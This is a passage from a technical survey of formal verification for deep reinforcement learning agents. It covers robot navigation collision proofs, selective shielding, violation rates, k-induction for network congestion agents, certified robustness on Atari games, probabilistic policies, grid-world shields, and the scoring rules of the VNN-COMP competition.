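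Collision checks usually took seconds, and the two-step check usually took minutes. Even though the network had only 32 hidden neurons, the twelve-step checks usually took a few hours, and almost 30% of them reached the 12-hour limit.

In their collision counts, Amir and colleagues included a violation only if "forward" outscored every other action by a minimum margin. They set the margin for each algorithm by measuring the gap between the two highest scores in ordinary episodes and choosing a value larger than 75% of those gaps. A policy that drives into an obstacle with a typical gap between its top two scores therefore passes. The margin lets them compare algorithms whose scores have different scales, but it also weakens the proofs, because the two policies that passed all six checks may still choose to drive into an obstacle by a smaller margin.

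A policy can also pass the collision checks by being too cautious, so Amir and colleagues measured how much free space each policy needs before it drives forward. They ran a binary search over obstacle distances, using the verifier to check whether the policy could choose "forward" at each distance. One of the two surviving policies could move forward once the obstacle was slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never did so at less than 0.88 m, which could prevent it from reaching a target near a wall.

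The policies also show that extra training can remove a safety property that an earlier version had, even though all the versions reach a high success rate. The five policies in each group shared a random seed and differed only in the number of training episodes. Amir and colleagues looked for groups in which a policy satisfied one of the two full-circle properties and a later policy violated it. They counted 21 such cases for DDQN, ten for Reinforce and one for PPO.

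A gradient attack can search for violations with less computation than a verifier. It starts from one input and changes it in small steps to raise the score of the unwanted action. On the collision properties, the attack found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. A researcher who relied on the attack would have treated about a third of the faulty cases as possibly safe.

### Particle World

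*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses mapless navigation and a simpler task, Particle World, in which an agent moves through a flat arena towards a target on one of five maps chosen at random. The agent observes its own position, the target's position and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. Its network, again with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, has one output per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, by a distance of 0.055 times that output.

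The safety property requires that no step is longer than the free distance in its direction. Checking single decisions usually can't guarantee safety over a whole episode, but here it can, because the obstacles don't move and the agent knows exactly how much space it has in the direction of travel. If every possible step is short enough, no sequence of steps can end in a collision.

Corsi and colleagues used PPO to train more than 250 agents on each of the two tasks, with 500 episodes per agent. The average success rate exceeded 90% in both tasks, and they selected the five best agents from each for closer study. They published a comparison of test runs and verifier results only for Particle World. The table combines this comparison with a second measurement of the same five agents, taken with a shield checking every action and with the shield switched off.

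| Agent (random seed) | Success rate | Collisions in 100 trials | Verifier's result | Collisions in second measurement, no shield | Actions replaced with shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95.6% | 0% | falsified | 0.33% | 9.6% |
| 66 | 97.3% | 0% | falsified | 0.21% | 5.6% |
| 239 | 91.3% | 0% | falsified | 0.27% | 5.3% |
| 251 | 95.3% | 0% | falsified | 0.41% | 11.0% |
| 258 | 94.2% | 0% | falsified | 0.62% | 10.9% |

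All five agents looked safe in the first hundred trials, where they failed only by not reaching the target. The verifier, however, found inputs at which each agent would hit a wall. The second set of trials supports the verifier, because each agent did collide occasionally. The two sets of trials are compatible because, if the percentages count episodes, even the worst agent would have a better than even chance of completing a hundred episodes without a collision.

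The last column shows that the shield replaced between 5% and 11% of the actions, although the agents rarely collided without it. One possible reason is that a shielded agent stays near the obstacle and repeatedly proposes the same unsafe step, as the eight-car platoon did. Corsi and colleagues don't break down the interventions in enough detail to confirm this.

### The violation rate

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) introduced the violation rate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* to measure how much of the input box is unsafe, which a verdict of "falsified" doesn't show. The violation rate is the share of the box's volume in which the agent breaks the property. The safe rate is the share in which it keeps the property.

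For example, suppose a robot has an obstacle close ahead and two inputs, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Input x is the distance to the obstacle within this close range, and t measures how directly the target lies ahead. The score for "forward" is x + t, and the score for "turn" is always 1.5, so the robot drives forward when x + t > 1.5. The inputs that meet this condition form a triangle in one corner of the square of possible inputs. Its area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the violation rate is 12.5%.

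A real network has no such formula for the area, so the verifier splits the box. In the example, it first cuts the square into four equal squares. In three of them x + t never exceeds 1.5, so they are safe. In the fourth, where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, the sum ranges from 1 to 2, so the verifier splits it again. Of the four smaller squares, one is safe, one is unsafe and two contain both safe and unsafe inputs. That makes 81.25% of the box safe, 6.25% unsafe and 12.5% undecided. Another round of splitting halves the undecided part and puts the violation rate between 9.4% and 15.6%.

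With many inputs, this takes a very long time. Corsi and colleagues shortened it by running the network on a sample of points from each piece, often just 20, and using the lowest and highest outputs as estimates of the bounds. On one test network whose true output range was 0.0091 wide, interval analysis gave a range of 11, while sampling gave 0.0063. The sampled range is much closer but too narrow, so the method can miss a violation and its results are not proofs. They call it semi-formal for this reason. For three ACAS Xu properties, its estimated safe rate was within one percentage point of the formal result, and it ran several times as fast.

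They then tracked the safe rate during training. In their version of mapless navigation, the robot moves at constant speed, has 19 distance readings and chooses only whether to turn. One property requires a right turn when obstacles are close on the left and in front, and the other is its mirror image. Around episode 25,000, the safe rate dropped. The agent had begun to take shorter routes that passed closer to obstacles, but the success rate stayed high and so did not reveal the change. A high safe rate is not enough to judge an agent either, since agents at the very start of training also scored well, mainly because they hardly moved.

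### Do the unsafe inputs occur in practice?

The violation rate treats every point in the box as equally likely, so Corsi and colleagues caution that it isn't the probability of a violation during use. In the example, that probability depends on where the target is when the robot gets close to obstacles. If the target is always almost straight ahead (t above 0.75) and all such inputs are equally likely, the robot makes the wrong choice 37.5% of the time. If the target is always well to one side (t below 0.5), the robot never makes the wrong choice.

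Some inputs in a box may be impossible. In Particle World, the agent's position and the map determine all four distances, but the verifier treats position and distances as independent. A counterexample could therefore combine a position in the middle of an open area with a wall directly beside the agent. This combination may not occur on any of the five maps, though it could on a sixth. The collisions in the second measurement show that the agents make fatal mistakes on the actual maps, but not that these mistakes occur at the verifier's counterexamples.

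Amir and colleagues argue that a Turtlebot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles, so any combination of readings is possible. They also tested policies on the physical robot and report that those flagged by the verifier did show the unwanted behaviour. This is good evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't show how often they would appear in an ordinary building. Reinforce and PPO produce policies that choose actions at random with certain probabilities. Amir and colleagues replaced these with versions that always take the highest-scoring action, and they note that for the random policies the method shows that a violation is possible but not how likely it is.

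Endless turning is especially sensitive to the exact situation. In one simulation, a robot switched between right and left turns forever, but adding an obstacle 30° to its left let it reach the target. On a real robot, sensor noise could have a similar effect, because the readings never repeat exactly. The minimum margin helps here because a little noise is less likely to change the decision and end the loop if the wrong action wins clearly.

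The properties do not cover every danger. At a distance of 0.2 m, neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart, so a table leg can stand between them without affecting any reading. In Corsi and colleagues' version of mapless navigation, the robot can also drive and turn at the same time. They acknowledge that even a policy that satisfies all five of their properties could hit an obstacle that no beam touches.

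### A shield that is usually off

Corsi and colleagues found that none of the agents they analysed was safe on every input, so they used the verifier's results to decide when an agent needs a shield. In Particle World, a shield that checked every action prevented all collisions, but each episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. The increase looks especially large because the network is tiny. Most of the checks were unnecessary because the agent's action was already safe.

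Their method first divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions:

1. A sampling tool splits the space into smaller and smaller regions. It marks a region as safe if none of the sampled inputs violates the property.
2. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, checks each region marked as safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 per agent in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't reduce safety.

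While the agent runs, the system looks up which region contains the current input and turns the shield on only if that region is unsafe. In Particle World, this limited the shield to 29% to 45% of decisions and reduced the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22. The one-off verification took about two hours per agent on a computing cluster.

Mapless navigation gave more varied results. A shield that was always on slowed the agents down by a factor of four to five. With the selective shield, three of the agents needed it for less than 4% of their decisions and took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as with no shield. The other two needed it for more than half of their decisions. Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for this task to save time, so the safe regions are based on sampling, which gives only probabilistic assurance where the shield is off.

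The guarantee for Particle World also has a possible gap. Corsi and colleagues say that, as in the earlier navigation study, they typically counted a violation only if the wrong action outscored the others by a given margin. If they did so when marking the safe regions, an agent could still choose a wrong action by less than that margin in a region where nothing checks it. The selective shield's results list computing times but no collision counts, so they don't show whether this happened.

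### Video quality and sending rates

Pensieve and Aurora are agents for computer networks. Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh presented in 2017, selects the quality of a streamed video. An online video consists of segments a few seconds long, each stored at several bitrates. Before each download, Pensieve picks a bitrate based on recent download speeds and times, the number of seconds of video in the player's buffer, the size of the next segment at each bitrate, the number of segments left and its last choice. The buffer runs empty and the video stops if the bitrate is too high, while a bitrate that is too low makes the picture worse than it needs to be.

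Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data. If the computer sends too fast, the network drops packets and delays grow. If it sends too slowly, capacity goes unused. At each step, Aurora receives three statistics: the latency gradient (whether delays are growing), the latency ratio (the current delay divided by the lowest so far) and the sending ratio (packets sent divided by packets the receiver confirmed). Its inputs are these statistics for the last ten steps, 30 numbers in total, and its single output is the change in sending rate.

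Landers and Doryab list properties that describe sensible reactions for both agents. Aurora must eventually raise its rate after a history of excellent conditions, and Pensieve must raise its resolution. For Aurora, "excellent" means a latency gradient near 0 and both ratios near 1 for all ten steps. Aurora doesn't have to raise its rate immediately, because a single cautious decision does no harm, but staying at a low rate forever would waste the connection.

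Part of Aurora's next input is known even though no one has equations for the rest of the internet. At each step, Aurora's history shifts by one place, so 27 of its 30 numbers carry over and only three are new. The shifting laser readings have the same structure. Five decisions in a row therefore involve 42 different numbers instead of 150. The verifier can let the new numbers take any value within a chosen range, so a proof covers every network whose statistics stay within that range.

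This freedom also produces unrealistic counterexamples. Suppose the verifier finds a run in which Aurora cuts its rate almost to zero while packet loss stays high. This could happen on a shared link, where other senders can keep the loss high, but not on a link that Aurora has to itself, where the loss would disappear as soon as Aurora stopped overloading it. Someone who knows computer networks has to judge which case the counterexample resembles.

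### From a few steps to all of them

Bounded model checking searches for runs of up to k steps that break a property. A tool makes k copies of the neural network, connects each copy's inputs to those of the previous copy, and gives the combined network to a verifier as one problem. The check for twelve left turns in a row was an example. If the search finds nothing, the property holds for k steps, but step k + 1 could still break it. A video has a fixed number of segments, so a long enough search could in principle cover all of Pensieve's decisions, but an Aurora connection has no fixed length.

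k-induction can extend the result to any number of steps. For a safety property, the verifier has to prove two things. The first is that no violation occurs in the first k steps. The second is that any k safe steps in a row, wherever they begin, lead to another safe step. Together they rule out a first violation, because the k steps before it would all have been safe.

For a property with "eventually", the verifier can instead show that no stretch of k steps goes by without the desired event. Take a simple agent that remembers the packet loss of the last three steps, l₁, l₂ and l₃, and changes its sending rate by

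u = 0.2 − (l₁ + l₂ + l₃)

The network has just recovered and there is no more loss, so the property requires the rate to rise eventually. For k = 1, the verifier finds a counterexample in which earlier losses of 0.5 and 0.5 make the history 0.5, 0.5, 0, and u is −0.8. For k = 2, one old loss is still in the history after the second step, and u is −0.3. For k = 3, the history must be 0, 0, 0, so u is 0.2 and the rate rises. The rate therefore rises within any three consecutive loss-free steps, whatever happened before them, so checking three steps proves the property for connections of any length.

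If the statistics stayed exactly constant, the same argument would work for Aurora after ten steps, when they had filled its longer history. All 30 inputs would then repeat, and the agent would make the same choice forever. One run of the neural network would show whether the agent raises its sending rate. The problem is difficult because real statistics vary within a range, and the agent might react badly to some particular pattern of small changes.

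In 2021, Eliyahu, Kazak, Katz and Schapira introduced whiRL, a tool that applies bounded model checking to agents such as Aurora and Pensieve. Later that year, Amir, Schapira and Katz added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. They used it to prove safety and liveness properties of network agents that earlier tools could not verify. These proofs hold only within the ranges that the researchers choose for the network's statistics.

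### Using disagreement to predict failure

Aurora trains on a simulated link with one sender and one receiver, but it is meant to work across the whole internet. For most unfamiliar inputs, nobody can specify the right sending rate, so there is no output condition to verify. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) compared agents with each other instead. They hypothesized that good agents make similar decisions while bad agents fail in different ways. If several independently trained agents disagree about an unfamiliar input, at least some of them are probably wrong.

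For each pair of agents, they define the disagreement as the largest difference between the two outputs anywhere in a chosen input box. To compute it, they join the two networks so that both receive the same input, and ask a verifier whether the outputs can differ by at least some amount. If the answer is yes, they try a larger amount, and if it is no, a smaller one. An agent's disagreement score is the average over its pairs with all the other agents:

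score(i) = (d(i, 1) + d(i, 2) + …) / (number of agents − 1)

For example, suppose three agents change the sending rate according to the sending ratio s. Agent A uses 1 − s, agent B uses 1.1(1 − s), and agent C does the same as A but never cuts the rate by more than 1. When s is between 1 and 2, no two agents differ by more than 0.1. If s can reach 8, A and B differ by at most 0.7, but C can differ from A by 6 and from B by 6.7. The scores are 3.35 for A, 3.7 for B and 6.35 for C. Agent C is the outlier, and it reacts too weakly to severe congestion.

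The selection method removes the 25% of agents with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats. Amir and colleagues tested it on 16 Aurora agents that had all earned high rewards in training. The initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity in training and 2 to 8 times in the test. The test link could store only a few waiting packets, so the agents faced extreme packet loss at the start.

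Only seven of the 16 agents coped with the new conditions. The first round of selection removed the four worst performers. By the end, the method had removed all nine poor agents and kept only the best performer. Amir and colleagues repeated the simulations with other probability distributions over the same range of inputs, and the removed agents again earned low rewards.

They also applied the method to cart-pole. The agents learned on a track that extended 2.4 units on either side of the centre, then had to balance the pole on an unfamiliar stretch between 2.4 and 10 units from the centre on one side. Eleven of the 16 failed there. The method kept three agents, all from the five that succeeded. In mountain car, with a different starting point and a more distant goal, the agents it selected also did better than those it removed.

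When Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with gradient searches, the method usually selected agents that generalised poorly. The searches often missed the largest difference between two agents, so the agents looked more alike than they were. This supports exact verification more strongly than the number of counterexamples found does, because the missed differences changed which agent a user would have deployed.

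Still, the verifier proves only how much the agents differ, not that any of them is right. Agents with the same architecture and training environment could all learn the same mistake, and the method would then favour them and remove a good agent that disagreed. This did not happen in the Aurora and cart-pole tests, even though the poor agents were in the majority both times, presumably because they also disagreed with each other. But the method discarded six of the seven good Aurora agents, so a high disagreement score is weak evidence against any single agent.

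## Games: Pong, Freeway, racing, bouncing ball and grid worlds

A verifier often can't use a video game's exact rules. The rules of an Atari game exist only as program code, and the agent usually sees only the screen. Researchers therefore either replace the game with a simpler one described by equations, or check only how the agent reacts to small changes in what it observes.

### Two versions of Pong

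Pong is a simple form of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and scores when the opponent misses the ball. The game ends when one player has 21 points, so an agent's total reward lies between −21 and 21.

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong's state changes, so they could not prove that an agent wins and checked only robustness, which doesn't require such a model. They proved correctness on a toy version, in which the paddle moves left and right along the bottom of the screen and a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the walls and the paddle without losing speed. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The agent loses when the ball reaches the bottom and the paddle isn't there.

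In both versions they used VIPER, the method that produced their cart-pole trees. A tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed value, so it divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box.

A tree that only copies recorded games of the network gets into unfamiliar states as soon as it makes a mistake. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records which action the network would have chosen in each state, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. It also selects examples in proportion to a weight:

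w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network plays on from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if it takes the worst action first and then plays on. The weight is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when the ball is flying away, so the tree uses its comparisons for the decisions that most affect the reward.

On Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 iterations of ten games each. The resulting tree had 769 nodes and achieved the perfect score of 21, matching the network it imitated. An older method without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A VIPER tree with only 127 nodes scored 20.

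The network plays from the picture, but the tree receives a few numbers extracted from the picture: the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Bastani and colleagues say there are seven variables, but their list contains eight.

The tree's robustness at a state is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Suppose a tree moves the paddle up if the ball is above height 50 and rising, and otherwise keeps it still. If the ball is at height 48 and falling at speed 1, its height would have to change by 2 and its velocity by 1 to reach the other box. The distance counts only the largest change, so the robustness is 2.

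The robustness radius of the 769-node tree ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 at five randomly chosen states, and each computation took less than three seconds. Bastani and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same variables and measured its robustness with Reluplex. This took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the states, but Reluplex returned no answer within an hour at the fifth.

These radii are hard to interpret because each is a single number that limits changes in position, speed and jerk alike. They also don't account for errors in the extraction step. If the program that reads the picture misidentified another white object as the ball, the error in the ball's position could be far larger than 2.8.

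### A proof that the agent never loses

The toy Pong field is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle is 8 units long. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.

The proof has to cover only one round, which starts with the ball anywhere in the upper half of the field, moving down. If the agent returns the ball from every such start, nothing can stop it from reaching the upper half again. The trip down and back covers at most 40 units, so it takes at most 40 steps. The ball is then in the starting region of the proof, so the same argument applies to every later round.

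Linear formulas describe how the ball and the paddle move within each of a finite number of regions, so the solver Z3 can search for a run in which the agent fails to return the ball.

Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network that kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree, which also played perfectly in tests. But Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

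Either of two changes fixed this. One added a comparison at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other made the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the agent never loses, and every check took less than about five seconds.

Lengthening the paddle changes the game instead of the agent, which may be possible for an engineer still designing a machine but not for a player who has to follow fixed rules.

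The counterexample also shows a weakness of verifying a tree that imitates a network. The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the copying introduced the fault. The final proof covers only the repaired tree, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults.

### Certifying decisions made from pixels

An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certified agents that play from such frames. Its method runs the network many times with random noise and uses the averages, without analysing the inside of the network.

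The agents had learned a Q-function, which predicts the return Q(s, a) of each action. CROP adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the frame and averages the scores over many noisy copies:

Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + noise, a)

The smoothed agent takes the action with the highest average. Two similar frames produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their average scores can't differ much. This leads to a certified radius:

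r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the average scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change to the frame is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. If this size is at most r, the smoothed agent chooses the same action.

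For example, with σ = 1, q₁ = 0.84 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.5. More noise increases the factor σ/2 but usually brings the scores closer together. If σ = 2 reduced q₁ to 0.6 and left q₂ at 0.5, the radius would fall to about 0.25. The best amount of noise therefore depends on the game and how the agent was trained.

Wu and colleagues estimated each average from 10,000 noisy copies and allowed for sampling error at a 95% confidence level. Under their formula, an action gets a certificate only if its score exceeds the second-highest score by about 2.4% of the full range. The certificate applies to the smoothed agent, not the original network. Running the network 10,000 times took between two and nine seconds per decision, which is much too slow to play the game live.

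One study compared agents from six training methods on Pong and on Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. On Freeway, ordinary training gave small radii whatever the noise level σ. RadialRL, a method that trains against the worst case within a small range of input changes, reached a radius of 1.6 at σ = 1. Two versions of SA-MDP, which penalises an agent if small input changes alter its preferred action, reached radii above 2.0 at σ = 4. The radii on Pong were much smaller, and most agents worked best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

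The more recent *CAMP in the Odyssey*, by Wang, Moore and colleagues, proposes making the radius itself a goal of training. The large differences between training methods on Freeway suggest that this is sensible.

In Pong, the radius is low while the ball moves towards the opponent, rises as the ball comes back, and drops again when the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen. A low radius is mostly harmless at those times, because it hardly matters where the agent moves its paddle. A robustness score averaged over all frames would count these moments as weaknesses, so it can make an agent look more fragile than it is.

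### How small a certified change is

A radius of 1.6 is small because it limits the change to the whole frame, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all 100,800 values, it lets each one change by 0.005, or about one of the 255 brightness levels. It is too small for a single pixel to turn from black to white, since that changes three colour values by 1 each, which has a size of √3 ≈ 1.73. Many Atari agents use a smaller grey version of the frame, in which a radius of 1.6 lets only two pixels turn from black to white.

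Moving an object is an even larger change. If a car in Freeway is ten pixels high and moves sideways by one pixel, about 20 pixels change along its front and back edges. If each colour value changes by half its range, the size of the change is √(20 × 3 × 0.25) ≈ 3.9, about twice the best radii. The certificate therefore does not establish whether the agent would react sensibly to a car one pixel closer, a car of another colour or a road with a different background.

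This robustness property covers faint noise over the whole picture, including noise that an attacker has designed to mislead the agent. As with any robustness property, the action that the noise leaves unchanged may still be a bad one.

### From certified actions to certified points

Wu and colleagues searched through the possible games to find how far an attack could lower the agent's total reward. They start from one fixed state and allow the attacker a change of size ε at every step. They apply the radius formula to each lower-ranked action to find which ones the attacker might be able to make the agent take. The search tries all of these actions, continues from each resulting state, and reports the lowest total reward it finds.

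On Freeway, this gave the RadialRL agent a guaranteed reward of 2 at ε = 1.2 with σ = 0.75, and 1 with σ = 1. At ε = 1.5, the guarantee was 1 with σ = 1.5 and disappeared at σ = 4. In Pong, the search produced a guarantee above zero only for small σ and weak attacks. For many attack strengths, an actual attack reduced the reward exactly to the guaranteed value, so no better guarantee was possible in those cases.

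The number of possible games can grow exponentially with their length, and some searches took four to five days to cover only 200 steps. In Pong, a strong agent scored a point about every 80 steps, so 200 steps are enough for two or three points out of 21. The guarantee also holds only for one starting state, and only if the same action in the same state always gets the same response from the game. Wu and colleagues could ensure this by fixing the random seed, but that would not be possible with a real opponent.

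A second method handles longer games by adding noise throughout and recording the rewards from 10,000 games of 500 steps. To guarantee the median reward under attack, it takes a much lower percentile of the rewards without an attack:

p′ = Φ(−ε√H / σ)

With H = 500 steps and an attack one tenth as large as the noise (ε = 0.1σ), p′ is 1.3%. The guaranteed median is then roughly the reward that only the worst 1.3% of the noisy games fell below. At ε = 0.2σ, p′ is about four in a million, and 10,000 games are too few to estimate the reward at that percentile. This method also assumes that the attacker fixes all changes in advance, so the guarantee does not hold against one who adapts during the game.

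### Smooth driving in TORCS

TORCS is a car-racing simulator with up to 89 sensor readings. The agent controls the steering, accelerator, brake, clutch and gears. Landers and Doryab describe how PIRL (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning) makes such an agent verifiable. Like VIPER, PIRL replaces the neural network with something simpler. PIRL uses a short program that computes commands from recent sensor readings.

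The smoothness property from the survey requires the last two acceleration commands to differ by at most 0.49 if the engine speed has hardly changed. This can be easy to prove for a program. If the program sets the command to 40 × (0.5 − engine speed) and the engine speed readings change by less than 0.006, the command changes by less than 40 × 0.006 = 0.24, so the property holds at every speed. Proving the same for a neural network would require bounds on many combinations of active and inactive neurons.

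PIRL's other property limits the size of the commands. If the engine speed reading is between 0 and 1 and the track position is between −1 and 1, the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08 and the acceleration command between −54.53 and 53.03. The usual racing interface for TORCS accepts steering values only from −1 to 1 and acceleration values only from 0 to 1, so the proof rules out extremely large commands but hardly restricts how the car drives.

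Neither property covers the edge of the track or other cars, so a program that steers gently into a wall satisfies both. To rule out crashes, a verifier would also need equations for the car and the track. Simple programs can also perform worse than neural networks, and Bastani and colleagues remark that this happens even on cart-pole.

### A bouncing ball and a policy that involves chance

In the bouncing ball task, a ball loses 10% of its energy each time it hits the ground. At each step, the agent either hits the ball downwards with a paddle, which adds speed, or does nothing. The paddle can't reach the ball when the ball is too low. The safety property is that the ball never stops bouncing.

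*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses the bouncing ball task to verify agents that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Such agents can be useful against an opponent who could exploit a predictable player. The verifier must then determine how likely the ball is to stop within k steps.

There are infinitely many combinations of height and speed, so the method groups similar states together. Within one group, the agent might hit the ball with a probability of 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in others. An interval Markov decision process stores this as a range of probabilities for each transition. The verifier then calculates the highest failure probability that the ranges allow:

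1. It encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a rectangle or an octagon.
2. It computes the lowest and highest probability of each action within the shape.
3. If a range is wider than a chosen threshold, it splits the shape and computes the ranges again.
4. It encloses the states that can follow each action in new shapes, and repeats these steps up to the horizon.
5. It finds the worst case over all the ranges.

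The result is an upper bound, which can be much higher than the true probability of failure. Suppose a miss always leads to failure and the probability of a hit ranges from 0.9 to 0.99, depending on the state. Over three attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. If the ball only visits states where the probability is 0.99, the true risk is about 3%.

For the bouncing ball, Bacci and Parker used a threshold of 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps. The ball started at a height between 5 and 9, with a speed between −0.1 and 0 in the small starting set and between −1 and 1 in the large one. To save time, the tool could merge a new shape into an earlier one that contained it.

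| Starting set | Shape | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rectangles | Yes | 0.0 | 1 min |
| Small | Octagons | Yes | 0.0 | 2 min |
| Large | Rectangles | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Large | Octagons | Yes | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Large | Rectangles | No | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Large | Octagons | No | 0.0 | 111 min |

The bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the approximation, because octagons show that the ball is safe from the same starting set.

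A failure probability of 0 is either exact or a very small number rounded to 0. The network's last operation, softmax, gives every action a probability greater than 0, so any sequence of 20 actions can occur, including one in which the agent never hits the ball. If the failure probability is exactly 0, the ball can't stop within 20 steps whatever the agent does, and an untrained agent would pass too. An exact 0 is plausible, because a ball that nobody hits still rises to almost half its original height after seven bounces.

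Over a longer period, the agent's choices do matter. Bacci's thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), shows a region of heights and speeds where the ball is out of reach and the agent cannot avoid failure. The agent has to hit the ball before it enters that region, which may be long before the ball stops.

Bacci and Parker's version of adaptive cruise control has a similar problem with short horizons. The agent starts 3 to 10 m behind a car that drives at 28 m/s. Its own speed is between 26 and 32 m/s, and it can only speed up or slow down by 1 m/s². Over seven steps, the upper bound on the probability of a collision ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the settings of the tool. Yet a car at 32 m/s needs a gap of 4²/2 = 8 m to slow to the speed of the car ahead. If it starts 3 m behind, it crashes even if it brakes constantly, so the 3.1% bound is only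 possible because the seven steps end before the crash. For most of their tasks, Bacci and Parker chose the longest horizon that the tool could handle in three hours.

### Shields in grid worlds and Pac-Man

Grid worlds suit shields well because they have only a few dozen states, so a program can work out in advance which actions are dangerous in each one.

Suppose the goal is four squares to the right of the start, with a pit halfway between them. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and every action costs 1, but the designer forgot to include the pit in the reward. The agent learns to walk straight ahead for a total of 6 points. If a shield blocks the step into the pit, the agent has to go up one row, pass the pit and come back down. This takes six actions instead of four, so the total falls to 4 points.

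To build the shield, a program first marks the pit as unsafe. It then marks every square from which all actions lead to an unsafe square, and repeats this until nothing changes. Finally, it forbids every action that leads to a marked square. In this example, the program marks only the pit. The shield forbids two actions and guarantees that the agent never enters the pit.

Chance makes such a guarantee impossible. Suppose the floor is slippery, and one move in ten goes in a random direction, with all four directions equally likely. Any action on a square next to the pit can now end in the pit, so the program marks that square too. It then marks the squares from which a slip can lead there, and eventually marks the whole grid.

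The shield then has to allow a small risk. The six-action route passes one square next to the pit, where the agent has a 2.5% chance of slipping in. An eight-action route one row higher reduces the risk to about 0.06%, because the agent would fall in only if it slipped towards the pit twice in a row. A limit of 3% therefore lowers the reward by two points and a limit of 1% lowers it by four, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how much reward to give up for a lower risk.

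Pac-Man adds moving dangers, with ghosts that chase the agent while it collects dots in a maze. In a maze with 100 squares and four ghosts, the agent and ghosts can be in 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of positions. Tracking which of 100 dots remain would multiply that number by 2¹⁰⁰. A shield can ignore the dots, since they affect the score but not the danger, and it can ignore ghosts that are too far away to reach the agent within the next few steps.

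The shield's risk estimate depends on how the ghosts move in the model. If they move at random in the model but chase the agent in the game, the shield underestimates the danger. Assuming that every ghost makes the worst possible move for the agent is safer, but the shield may then keep the agent out of every narrow corridor, and the agent would survive without collecting the last dots.

A shield doesn't always reduce the score, because it can prevent early deaths during training, giving the agent longer games and more practice at collecting dots. However, an agent that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid ghosts by itself, so its results with the shield on are weak evidence of how it would play without one.

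## How competitions compare the tools

Developers of a new verifier usually choose the tasks, time limits and computer for their own experiments, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Two yearly competitions run tools from several groups under shared conditions. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) sets step-wise problems and ranks the tools. ARCH-COMP has a category for closed-loop problems with neural network controllers and publishes the results without ranking the tools.

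### The rules of VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP began in 2020. Since 2021, each instance has consisted of two files in standard formats, an ONNX file with the network and a VNN-LIB file with the property. The VNN-LIB file contains the conditions a counterexample must meet. For the property that the wall vehicle stands still near the wall, those conditions would be an input between 0 and 2 and an output above 0.

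The format can't express equations of motion or comparisons between an output and an input, so benchmark designers build both into the network itself.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the rules for 2025. Each team chose one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent, one with many processor cores and two with a graphics processor. Teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final instances. The scoring was:

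- Correct proof or correct counterexample: 10 points
- Wrong result: −150 points
- Timeout, crash or "unknown": 0 points

At these rates, guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. Earlier editions gave extra points for speed, but in 2025 every proof finished within the time limit earned the same number of points.

If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They have no similar check for proofs, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

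The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. A single error can therefore cancel a good result on a small benchmark. On one with twelve instances, CORA solved eleven and got one wrong, which left it with −40 points and a score of 0. NNV solved only three, without errors, and scored 25.

The teams also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025. The other nine each got at least one vote and formed the extended track. Tool developers can propose benchmarks too, and the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or co-proposed at least seven of the 25.

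### The 2025 ranking

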